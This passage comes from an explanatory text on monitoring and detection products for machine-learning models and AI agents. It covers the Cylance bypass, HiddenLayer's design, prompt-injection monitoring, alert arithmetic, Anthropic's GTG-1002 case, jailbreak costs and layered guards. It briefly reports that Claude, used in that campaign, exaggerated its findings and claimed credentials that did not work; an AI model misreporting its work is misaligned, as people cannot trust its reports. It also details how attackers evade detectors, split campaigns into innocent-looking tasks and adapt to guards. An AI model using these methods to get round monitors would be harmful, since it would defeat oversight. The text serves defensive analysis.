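Unlike Anthropic, most companies that deploy a model don't employ people to look for misuse of it, and security vendors have been selling them monitoring products since 2022. The vendors borrowed the idea from endpoint detection and response (EDR), software that records activity on laptops and servers, checks for signs of an attack and helps security staff stop it. Machine learning detection and response (MLDR) does the same with a model's inputs and outputs. AI detection and response (AIDR) is the newer name for products that also cover chatbots and agents.

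Former staff of the antivirus company Cylance founded HiddenLayer, which calls its machine-learning detection and response (MLDR) product the first of its kind. They trace the idea to a 2019 attack on Cylance's model.

### The Cylance bypass

Cylance's antivirus used a neural network to decide whether a program was malicious. A model like this can recognise malware that nobody has catalogued yet. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019), by the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber, describes how the firm's researchers got past the antivirus.

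Cylance's antivirus ran on customers' computers, so the researchers had direct access to the model. Its log recorded a score for each file, from −1,000 for the most malicious to +1,000 for the most harmless. They changed one byte of Mimikatz, a password-stealing tool, and the altered file scored −852. They gave Cylance credit for this, since they estimated that the change was enough to get past more than half of rival products. After studying the code, they could call the scoring function from a small program of their own and follow the calculation step by step.

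The engine described each file by 7,000 numbers. It multiplied these by a matrix to get 256 numbers, multiplied those by another matrix to get 256 more, and reduced the result to one score. Changing most of the 7,000 numbers without breaking the program would have been hard. But many of them depended on which strings of text appeared in the file, and adding text to the end of a program doesn't normally affect how it runs.

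The researchers still had to find text that raised the score. Cylance kept a separate list of approved program families that could override the model, and the list included an online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had also retrained the model after false alarms on this game, which would have taught it to treat the game's text as a sign of a harmless file. Appending text from the game to Mimikatz raised its score from −852 to +999. The method worked on all of the ten most common malware programs of May 2019. With the text appended several times, it also worked on 88.54% of a sample of 384 malicious files.

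Skylight published its findings on 18 July 2019 without telling Cylance first (Loeb, 2019, *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*). Cylance released a patch three days later. According to CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), the patch added checks for tampering, strengthened the model against features with too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

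Cylance said it had fully fixed the problem. It also said the bypass had a 50% success rate in its own tests and, as SC Media reported, disputed that it was universal. The CERT Coordination Center expected no easy solution, because an attacker could almost certainly exploit the remaining features. On 7 September, Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition and that it had been unable to check the business edition.

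HiddenLayer (2022) quotes its chief executive, Chris Sestito, as saying that the founders led the "relief effort" at Cylance after an attack on its model. HiddenLayer doesn't name Skylight, but its descriptions match Skylight's attack.

The case supports only part of the argument for monitoring. Skylight's researchers tested files on their own copy of the model, so a product that monitors queries to a server would not have detected their search. It might have caught criminals who used the result, since many unrelated files would have ended in the same text. Cylance apparently learned of the attack from Skylight's post, and a quick change to the model limited the damage.

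### HiddenLayer's 2022 design

Avendano (2022), in *Safeguarding AI with AI Detection and Response*, sets out HiddenLayer's case for its product. He argues that making a model robust costs accuracy, speed and retraining, and that operators should at least be able to see when someone is attacking them. The system works as follows:

1. The customer installs a small program, the client, around the model.
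2. For every request, the client sends the input vector (the list of numbers the model processes) and the model's prediction to HiddenLayer's servers.
3. HiddenLayer's software looks for suspicious patterns, using a mixture of fixed rules and machine learning that the company keeps secret.
4. When it finds one, it sends an alert to HiddenLayer's dashboard or to a log-analysis tool that the customer's security team already uses, such as Splunk.
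5. An analyst on that team checks the alert and can pass it to the data scientists who maintain the model.

Each alert contains a category, a description and a MITRE ATLAS identifier. MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, introduced ATLAS in 2021 as a public catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems. ATLAS lists tactics (the attacker's aims at each stage), techniques for achieving them, and case studies. One case study is the Cylance bypass, according to AVID (2023), a database of flaws in AI systems. An analyst new to attacks on models can use the identifier to look up how that kind of attack works. The identifier does not show how likely the alert is to be correct.

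Avendano writes that HiddenLayer never sees a customer's sensitive data and can't reconstruct it, because it receives only vectors. This can't be true for every model. An image classifier's input vector may be the picture's colour values in order, and anyone who has that vector and knows the picture's width and height can display the picture. Customers therefore need to find out what their vectors contain.

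To demonstrate the need for the product, HiddenLayer ran four public attack tools. One was MalwareRL, which keeps altering a malicious program until a detector scores it as harmless. It set off "a flurry of alerts" when the client was installed around the target model. The other three were an attack that changes a single pixel, HopSkipJump against a model that detects credit-card fraud, and KnockoffNets. Avendano explains how a monitor could notice each of these three attacks but doesn't report that HiddenLayer's product did.

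Even for MalwareRL, he doesn't say how many queries came before the first alert, or whether the attack had already succeeded by then. He doesn't report a detection rate, a false-alarm rate on honest traffic or a test against an attacker who knew about the monitoring. His proposed method for catching HopSkipJump compares inputs from the same requester. Earlier work on stateful detection found that an attacker with many accounts can get around this. HiddenLayer also claims that the product analyses "billions of model interactions per minute", which measures its capacity rather than how many attacks it catches.

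### Prompts, agents and tool calls

The later products monitor other parts of an application as well as the model's input and output. In an undated datasheet for its AIDR product, HiddenLayer lists prompt injection and leaks of personal data alongside the older threats of evasion and model theft. The company claims that the product adds no performance overhead. It also claims that the product covers more than 64 attack tactics and techniques from ATLAS and a similar list for language models, though a product can cover a technique in this sense and still miss most attacks that use it.

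CrowdStrike, a large endpoint security vendor, now also sells AI detection and response (AIDR). Its *AI Detection and Response (AIDR)* describes the product as protection for AI on employees' computers, in cloud systems and in software that companies rent online. The company says the product can also protect AI agents and find "shadow AI", meaning AI tools that staff use without their employer's knowledge.

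Microsoft's Prompt Shields is narrower. It looks for attacks in users' prompts and in documents, according to *Prompt-injection firewalls & guardrails*, Agent Security Index's directory of such tools. For agents built on Microsoft's Foundry platform, a preview feature also scans the output of some tools. Injections often reach agents through tool output, such as a web page the agent has just fetched.

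Monitoring the whole chain of events can supply information that a text filter lacks. The email described earlier, which asks for an invoice to be paid into a new bank account, could have come from a supplier or a thief. A monitor that also records the user's request and the agent's call to the payment system can check whether the new account number came from the user or only from the email, and hold the payment if it came only from the email. It would also hold payments to honest suppliers who had changed banks, but someone could confirm those by telephone.

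Detectors have not caught up with this change. *Can Open-Source Guardrails Really Protect AI Agents?*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, notes that developers train most guard models on a system's inputs and outputs, not the steps in between. In its tests, some open-source guard models showed promise at detecting prompt injection, but there were critical gaps in protecting agents' tool calls.

### Responding to an alert

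In 2022, Avendano promised customers four kinds of response: limiting or blocking access, altering the model's scores, redirecting traffic, and passing the case to a person. He described them in the future tense and did not demonstrate any of them.

#### Rate limits

Limiting a suspicious customer to a few requests a minute is the mildest response. It slows a query attack and gives staff time to investigate, while a customer flagged by mistake still gets some service. At 10 requests a minute, an attack that needs 1,000 queries takes 100 minutes, but an attacker who spreads the queries over 20 accounts can finish in five minutes. A rate limit does nothing against a transfer attack that sends only the finished adversarial example. It also hampers honest customers who run agents, because agents make many requests in quick succession.

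#### Blocking

Refusing to answer a query denies the attacker the information in that answer. Blacklight stopped all eight query attacks this way in its designers' tests. Closing the account goes further, but harms an honest customer more if the alert was wrong.

Attackers can also take over accounts that an operator is reluctant to close. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole a company's keys for AI services, then used one of them to run further attacks for about three weeks. To the operator, the traffic would have looked like a paying customer's, and revoking the key would have cut off that customer too.

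Visible blocks also help attackers search for an attack that works, because each block shows that the last attempt failed. The same report describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if they had, rewrote it until it went undetected. Those products protected ordinary computers, but an attacker could use the same method against a model that visibly refuses suspicious requests.

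#### Altered scores

Operators can alter scores to mislead attackers who estimate slopes from them. Suppose a small change to one colour value lowers a score by 0.002. If the operator adds random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to every score, the noise hides that difference. An attacker who sends the original and the changed image 200 times each and averages the answers can estimate the difference with an error of about 0.001. That takes 400 queries for a single slope, and exact repeats are easy to detect.

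Altering the returned scores is gradient masking by the server, so it does not weaken attacks that need only labels, just as MemGuard did not. It also makes the scores less accurate for customers who rely on them. A bank that ranks doubtful payments by score, for example, may check the wrong payments first.

The operator could also return false labels, which would disrupt label-only attacks. But every false alarm would then give an honest customer a wrong answer, with no way to tell that it was wrong.

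#### Redirected traffic

The operator can send suspicious requests to a decoy model instead of refusing them, and study what the attacker does. The attacker wastes queries and may reveal which inputs they are trying to get past the real model. The operator has to build and maintain the decoy, and customers redirected by mistake also get its answers.

The decoy's answers also have to be similar to the real model's, or an attacker with a second account will notice the difference. But a close imitation is a good substitute model for developing a transfer attack, and Papernot and colleagues' attack on MetaMind succeeded with a fairly inaccurate substitute. An attack that works on a convincing decoy would therefore probably work on the real model.

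#### Human triage

A human reviewer can look up the account's history, ask the customer what they are doing and choose a proportionate response. Human review is the best safeguard against punishing honest customers, but it is slow. In one break-in that Anthropic describes, the attacker went from one stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems in about three hours, so an alert read the next morning would have been of little use.

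Few products go beyond these measures. *A Field Guide to the AI Security Market* (Zeltser, 2026) draws on a catalogue that Zeltser and Sounil Yu maintain. It sorts AI security products by the six functions in NIST's cybersecurity framework. More than 100 of the products protect or monitor the data that passes through running AI systems. Fewer than a dozen have any features for responding to an incident or recovering from one, as the framework defines these functions, such as suspending an agent's credentials or undoing its actions. Blocking a request as it arrives probably counts as protection in this scheme, so the shortage is of products that act afterwards. Zeltser advises companies to assign response to their own staff, with written procedures.

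### How many alerts are real

How much work an alert system creates depends mainly on its false positive rate, because attacks are rare. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious, and the detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests. It raises 95 true alerts and 1% of 999,900, or 9,999, false ones. Fewer than one alert in 100 is real. In general,

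share of alerts that are real = d × m / (d × m + f × (1 − m))

where d is the detection rate, f the false positive rate and m the malicious share of the traffic. The table shows the effect of lowering f, with the time needed if an analyst spends five minutes on each alert.

| False positive rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share that are real | Time to check them all |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
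| 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| 0.1% | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% | 91 hours |
| 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% | 16 hours |

A detector that caught all 100 attacks but still flagged 1% of harmless requests would raise the share of alerts that are real attacks only from 0.94% to 0.99%. The assumed rate of 100 attacks per million requests affects that share much more than the detection rate does, and few operators know the true attack rate for their own traffic. If attacks were ten times rarer, fewer than 1% of alerts would be real attacks even with a false positive rate of 0.1%.

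An operator can do far better by counting flagged requests per account before alerting an analyst. Suppose the million requests come from 10,000 accounts that send 100 each, and all 100 malicious requests come from one account. At a false positive rate of 1%, the system flags an average of one request from each honest account, but about 95 from the attacker. If it alerts an analyst only when an account has at least ten flagged requests, it will find the attacker, and the chance that even one of the 9,999 honest accounts reaches ten is about one in a thousand.

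This calculation wrongly assumes that false alerts are spread randomly across users. A chemistry teacher or a security researcher may trigger a detector with most of their requests, so their accounts would reach ten alerts quickly. The attacker can also stay below the threshold by sending one malicious request from each of 100 accounts. Linking those accounts requires other evidence, such as the shared payment methods that Anthropic found when it investigated the copying of Claude.

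### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic says that in mid-September 2025 it detected a group using Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into other organisations' computers. Its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) calls the group GTG-1002 and describes it as sponsored by the Chinese state.

The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins. The human operators chose the targets and approved the main steps. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data. (It also slowed the attackers down, by exaggerating what it had found and claiming to have passwords that didn't work.)

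The attack would have been hard to detect by checking one request at a time, because the operators told Claude that they worked for security firms and were carrying out authorised tests, and they split the campaign into tasks that each looked legitimate on its own. Anthropic says the sustained activity eventually revealed the attack. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several operations per second, faster than any person could type.

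Over the next ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, notified affected organisations and coordinated with the authorities. Afterwards it improved its classifiers for cyberattacks and began prototyping ways to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

The investigation took ten days, but Anthropic doesn't say when the campaign began, so outsiders can't tell how long it ran undetected or whether the successful break-ins came before or after the first alert. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, and human review took two to ten minutes. An account that stays open for one more day could therefore be used for several such attacks.

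The case is still good evidence that monitoring can work where filters fail. Anthropic could cut the group off because every request went through its servers. If the attackers had run a model with published weights on their own machines, no provider would have seen the requests. Anthropic also had information beyond its own traffic. *Threat Intelligence* lists outside partners and public sources among the ways the company learns of misuse, and a customer who buys a monitoring product may have neither.

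Anthropic later analysed 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It classified their methods with ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks, rather than ATLAS. ATT&CK fits because these attackers used the model as a tool against other systems, whereas ATLAS covers attacks on the model itself. The 832 were only some of the accounts Anthropic banned. A count of bans isn't enough to judge how accurate the monitoring is without the number of honest accounts it flagged and an estimate of how many attackers it missed.

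### Independent tests

Detection-and-response products have had almost no independent testing. In March 2026, NSS Labs (2026), a company that tests security products, wrote that nobody had yet validated AI guardrails, firewalls and runtime protection through standardised independent testing. Two days later, SecureIQLab likewise wrote in *Up to 20 AI Firewall Vendors Face First Independent Security Validation* (2026) that vendors' claims had rested on tests they ran themselves. Both companies were announcing their own test programmes, so they had a reason to stress the gap.

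Eight of the 32 scenarios in SecureIQLab's plan check for false positives, with inputs such as harmless prompts that quote malicious text. The plan also penalises a product that blocks an attack without raising an alert, since the security team would then have nothing to investigate. SecureIQLab meant to start testing up to 20 vendors in April and publish in time for a conference in August. AMTSO's *SecureIQLab AI Security CyberRisk Validation Methodology v1.0* (2026), an entry in the register of a security-testing standards body, lists a publication date of 20 July but no results. No scores for individual products seem to have appeared since.

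NSS Labs plans hundreds of thousands of test runs, including some on agents' use of tools. It doesn't show vendors all the test cases in advance, which makes it harder for them to tune their products to the test. But its independence is open to question. *NSS Labs backs AI guardrail tests amid security fears* (Knowles, 2026) reports that NSS Labs' white paper on guardrail testing had support from F5, Amazon's cloud division and Microsoft, all of which sell guardrails.

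The closest published results are for a different kind of product, web application firewalls. In August 2026, SecureIQLab reported testing 12 of them with 1,608 attacks and 1,487 harmless requests. On prompt injection, nine of the 12 scored 100% and the lowest scored 35%. Nine perfect scores suggest that the attacks were too easy to distinguish between the products. Adaptive attackers have beaten the guard models Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor more than 90% of the time.

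The same firewalls averaged 96.0% on avoiding false positives. If this is the share of harmless requests that they let through, their false positive rate was 4%, and the million requests in the earlier example would produce about 40,000 false alerts. SecureIQLab may have chosen harmless requests that were harder to classify than ordinary traffic, as *A Comparative Evaluation of AI Agent Security Guardrails* (2026) did. It reports that Amazon's guardrails passed 89.8% of harmless cases, the second-best result, but the researchers had picked ambiguous cases from mostly harmful datasets. That score is useful for comparing products but is a poor guide to how many alerts a customer would get.

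None of these tests measures how soon a product raises its first alert during an attack, or whether the response stops the attack before it succeeds. Zeltser recommends that buyers try a few products in their own systems. A buyer can estimate the false positive rate on its own traffic by running each product for a month with blocking switched off and having staff check a random sample of the alerts. Finding the detection rate is harder, because the buyer would have to hire people to attack the model and let them adapt their attacks to the product.

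## What a breakable defence is worth

Nearly every defence covered so far has failed against someone who studied it. A sceptic can conclude from this that such defences are worthless:

1. Attackers adapt to the defence they face.
2. They know how it works, or can find out.
3. Computing power is cheap, so slowing an attack down doesn't stop it.
4. A defence that falls to an adaptive attack therefore gives no security.

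The second premise goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote in 1883 that a military cipher must remain safe even if the enemy learns its full design. The third comes from Athalye and colleagues, who consider it meaningless to limit an attacker to, say, a few thousand iterations. Nasr and colleagues adopt both premises because they want to find out whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break.

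These premises are good rules for testing a defence, but each is only partly true of the attackers an operator will meet. The conclusion also depends on the assumption that a defence has no value unless it stops the best attacker.

### Attackers who copy

Many attackers use existing techniques. For example, attackers got phishing pages past a commercial detector by cropping and blurring images by hand. Nasr and colleagues broke all twelve defences they tested, but they still call guard models useful within limits because these models block some unsophisticated and opportunistic attacks.

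However, attackers who can't adapt an attack to the defence themselves can reuse a published one with almost no effort, so a single skilled attacker who shares results can weaken the defence against everyone else. The value of the defence then depends on how quickly the operator can repair it. An operator who hosts the model can block a published attack for every customer at once. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) points out that when a model's weights are published, users can switch off any monitoring, and the developer can't repair the copies they already have.

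### Secrets that an operator can replace

Kerckhoffs objected to ciphers that rely on a secret design, which many people have to know and nobody can change quickly. He did not object to a short secret key, which the users share and can replace if the enemy learns it.

Few defences for machine-learning models have anything like a key. MELON's secret was the design of its check, and hiding it from attackers stopped only about one attack in five. Blacklight's salt is closer to a key because it is a random number that the operator can change at any time, although changing it makes the stored fingerprints useless. The salt stopped one of the attacks that Blacklight's own designers tried.

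Athalye and colleagues say a compelling test should at least reveal the model's architecture and training algorithm to the attacker and allow queries. A defender may keep the weights secret and count that as protection, provided they state this when they describe what the defence achieves.

### The price of a success

Athalye and colleagues are right that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make a model more robust. Nasr and colleagues distinguish that kind of delay from the difficulty of breaking a cipher. Trying every 128-bit key at a trillion guesses a second would take about 10¹⁹ years, so no realistic budget is large enough. If a defence can be broken with a day's computing on a cluster of graphics cards, an attacker can choose to pay for it.

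How much a breakable defence hinders an attacker depends on where the attack runs. Another thousand steps on the attacker's own machine take a little computing time, and nobody sees them. If the attacker has to query a monitored service, they pay for the queries and can lose accounts when queries are flagged.

Suppose each attack attempt costs $2 and half of all attempts succeed, so that a success costs $4 on average. A defence that lowers the success rate to 1% raises this to $200. That would deter an attacker who expects to make $50 from a success, but not one who expects to steal $50,000. An operator whose attackers mostly expect to gain little would therefore prefer whichever model in Athalye and colleagues' comparison costs more to attack, even though it is no more robust than the other.

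*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what an attacker would have to spend to reliably jailbreak each of four leading language models for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300 each, and jailbreaking Grok in its weakest field cost $24. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak below an estimated $14,000.

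The last figure depends on the attacks FAR.AI tried, so a better attack might cost less. According to the security vendor Penligent, OpenAI's documentation says that the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before GPT-5.6's release, some within hours. OpenAI fixed the ones it was told about, which may be why FAR.AI's attacks failed later. The institute expected further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

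A high price for breaking a model also protects its operator more than the public. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack and finds one model too expensive to break can break another for $24, if that one is capable enough.

### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Its 2025 report compares two unnamed systems released six months apart, both tested on requests for help with biological misuse.

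| | Earlier system | Later system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert time | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours |
| Attack used | A publicly known flaw | A new universal jailbreak |
| Result | Succeeded | Succeeded about equally well |

Breaking the later system took roughly 40 times as much effort. The institute attributes progress of this kind to additional layers of protection at several companies, including training that makes models better at refusing, real-time monitors such as Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, and faster repair of jailbreaks. It doesn't say which of these the later system had, so the comparison can't show how much each contributed.

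The institute has nevertheless found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, and the answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. Seven hours is one working day for one specialist, and the figure comes from a single pair of systems in one of the best-defended fields. The institute found much less progress outside biological misuse, and some recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks.

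The time needed to break a defence also depends on who is attacking it. Participants in Anthropic's first prize programme spent thousands of hours on a guarded model without finding a universal jailbreak, and the institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its own staff. If so, a defence that delays a specialist for a day may stop most other people altogether, at least until the specialist's method becomes public. Automation could erode this advantage. Language models already try to break published image defences for a few dollars each, although they fail on most of them.

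Newer models don't become harder to attack simply by becoming more capable. Across the models in a public attack competition, the institute found that scores on a difficult science test explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097). It thinks the developer's investment in safeguards matters most.

The institute argues that defences it can break are still useful because they delay attackers. If the most capable models are also the best defended, defenders learn of a dangerous capability before attackers can easily use it. Governments and companies can prepare during this interval, which the report calls an "adaptation buffer". It ends when somebody releases an equally capable model without good safeguards.

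The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also treats jailbreaks as a matter of degree in a draft framework. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the framework scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on four measures: how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how widely it applies, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The added capability matters most. A jailbreak that helps someone flood a website with traffic would score 0 on that measure if it were no better than a service already for sale. The framework covers only cyberattacks, and the Forum advises against relying on it while comments are still being collected.

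### When layers multiply

Operators often respond to weak defences by using several. Suppose each of two guards misses 10% of attacks. If their failures are independent, the pair misses 0.10 × 0.10, or 1%. The general rule is

chance that both miss = chance that the first misses × chance that the second misses what the first missed

The second factor equals 10% only if getting past the first guard doesn't change the chance of getting past the second. If every input that gets past one also gets past the other, the factor is 100% and the second guard adds nothing.

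He and colleagues measured this factor for three of the image detectors described earlier. They built adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 to fool one detector and counted how many also fooled the others.

| Built to fool | Also fooled classifier on images | Also fooled classifier on inner layers | Also fooled kernel density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier on images | – | 43% | 96% |
| Classifier on inner layers | 51% | – | 92% |
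| Kernel density | 21% | 18% | – |

If the classifier on images missed 10% of attacks and kernel density then missed 96% of those, the pair would miss 9.6%, which is hardly better than the classifier alone. An attacker can choose which detector to start from, so the defender can't rely on the better results in the bottom row.

An attacker who knows all the layers can attack them together instead of relying on luck. He et al. did this by attacking the classifier and the highest of the three detectors' scores at the same time. The average Euclidean change they needed rose by about 60%, from 0.11 without any detector to 0.18 with all three, but it was still invisible.

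Their results for feature squeezing were similar. On MNIST, fooling the full detector took a change of 4.76, compared with 3.86 for its strongest component, which reduces colour depth. On CIFAR-10, fooling the full detector took only 0.601, compared with 0.945 for the component alone. Adding a check shouldn't make a system easier to fool. An image that fools the full detector will nearly always fool the component too, so the attack on the component probably missed smaller changes that would have worked.

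*ATHENA* (2020) is more hopeful. It describes a defence that trains many classifiers, each on images altered in a different way, and combines their answers, for instance by majority vote. Two or three alterations were not enough against every type of attack, but the results suggested that classifiers in a larger and more varied set could cover each other's weaknesses. That is plausible for attacks that ignore the defence, but adding classifiers alone may not help much against attacks that take it into account. One of the defences that He and colleagues broke uses 21 classifiers on MNIST, 20 of which recognise only some of the ten digits. They added up the losses of all the classifiers that could vote for their chosen wrong label, and the attack succeeded on every image, with a change 81% larger than was needed to fool a single classifier.

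Guard models for language models have the same problem. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still got past several guards used together. Guards trained on similar collections of old jailbreaks probably miss many of the same attacks.

Even independent layers multiply the protection only within a single attempt. If two such guards each miss 10% of attacks, an attacker needs about 100 attempts on average to get past both. But if the refusals reveal which guard blocked an attempt, the attacker may be able to get past the first in about 10 attempts, keep what worked, and get past the second in about 10 more, for a total of about 20. Giving the same refusal whichever guard blocked the attempt makes this harder.

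Layers are more likely to fail independently when they rely on different information. A guard model classifies an email by its wording, so a phrase that gets past it has no effect on a rule that puts a hold on any payment to an account the user didn't supply. Both can still fail, for example if the attacker has taken over the user's own account, but that requires something other than rewriting the email.

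### Trusting a defence too much

NIST's 2025 taxonomy accepts much of the sceptic's case. NIST says that for many tasks no machine-learning algorithm has been proven secure, and that mitigations are designed in an ad hoc and fallible way. It also warns of trade-offs, since a system optimised only for accuracy tends to be less robust. NIST still supports using mitigations, and treats their limits as a reason to manage the remaining risk. For prompt injection, it suggests that designers assume some attacks will succeed and restrict what a model exposed to untrusted material can do.

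An operator who overestimates a defence does the opposite and gives the model more access. The effect on losses can be large, because

expected loss = attempts × success rate × damage per success

The defence lowers the success rate, while the extra access raises the damage.

Suppose a company's agent reads email from suppliers and receives 200 prompt injections a year. If the agent only sorts the mail, each successful injection costs $100. If it can also pay invoices, each one costs $5,000. The company buys a guard that let through 1% of attacks in the vendor's tests but lets through 95% when the attacker adapts. The table gives the expected loss per year.

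| | Agent sorts mail | Agent also pays invoices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No guard, every injection succeeds | $20,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Guard performs as in the vendor's tests | $200 | $10,000 |
| One attacker in ten adapts | $2,080 | $104,000 |
| Every attacker adapts | $19,000 | $950,000 |

Before the company bought the guard, it let the agent only sort mail and lost $20,000 a year. Going by the vendor's figure, it could add the guard, let the agent pay invoices as well, and lose only $10,000. But if one attacker in ten adapts, it loses $104,000, which is $84,000 more than it lost before. If it had bought the same guard and kept the agent sorting mail, it would have saved almost $18,000.
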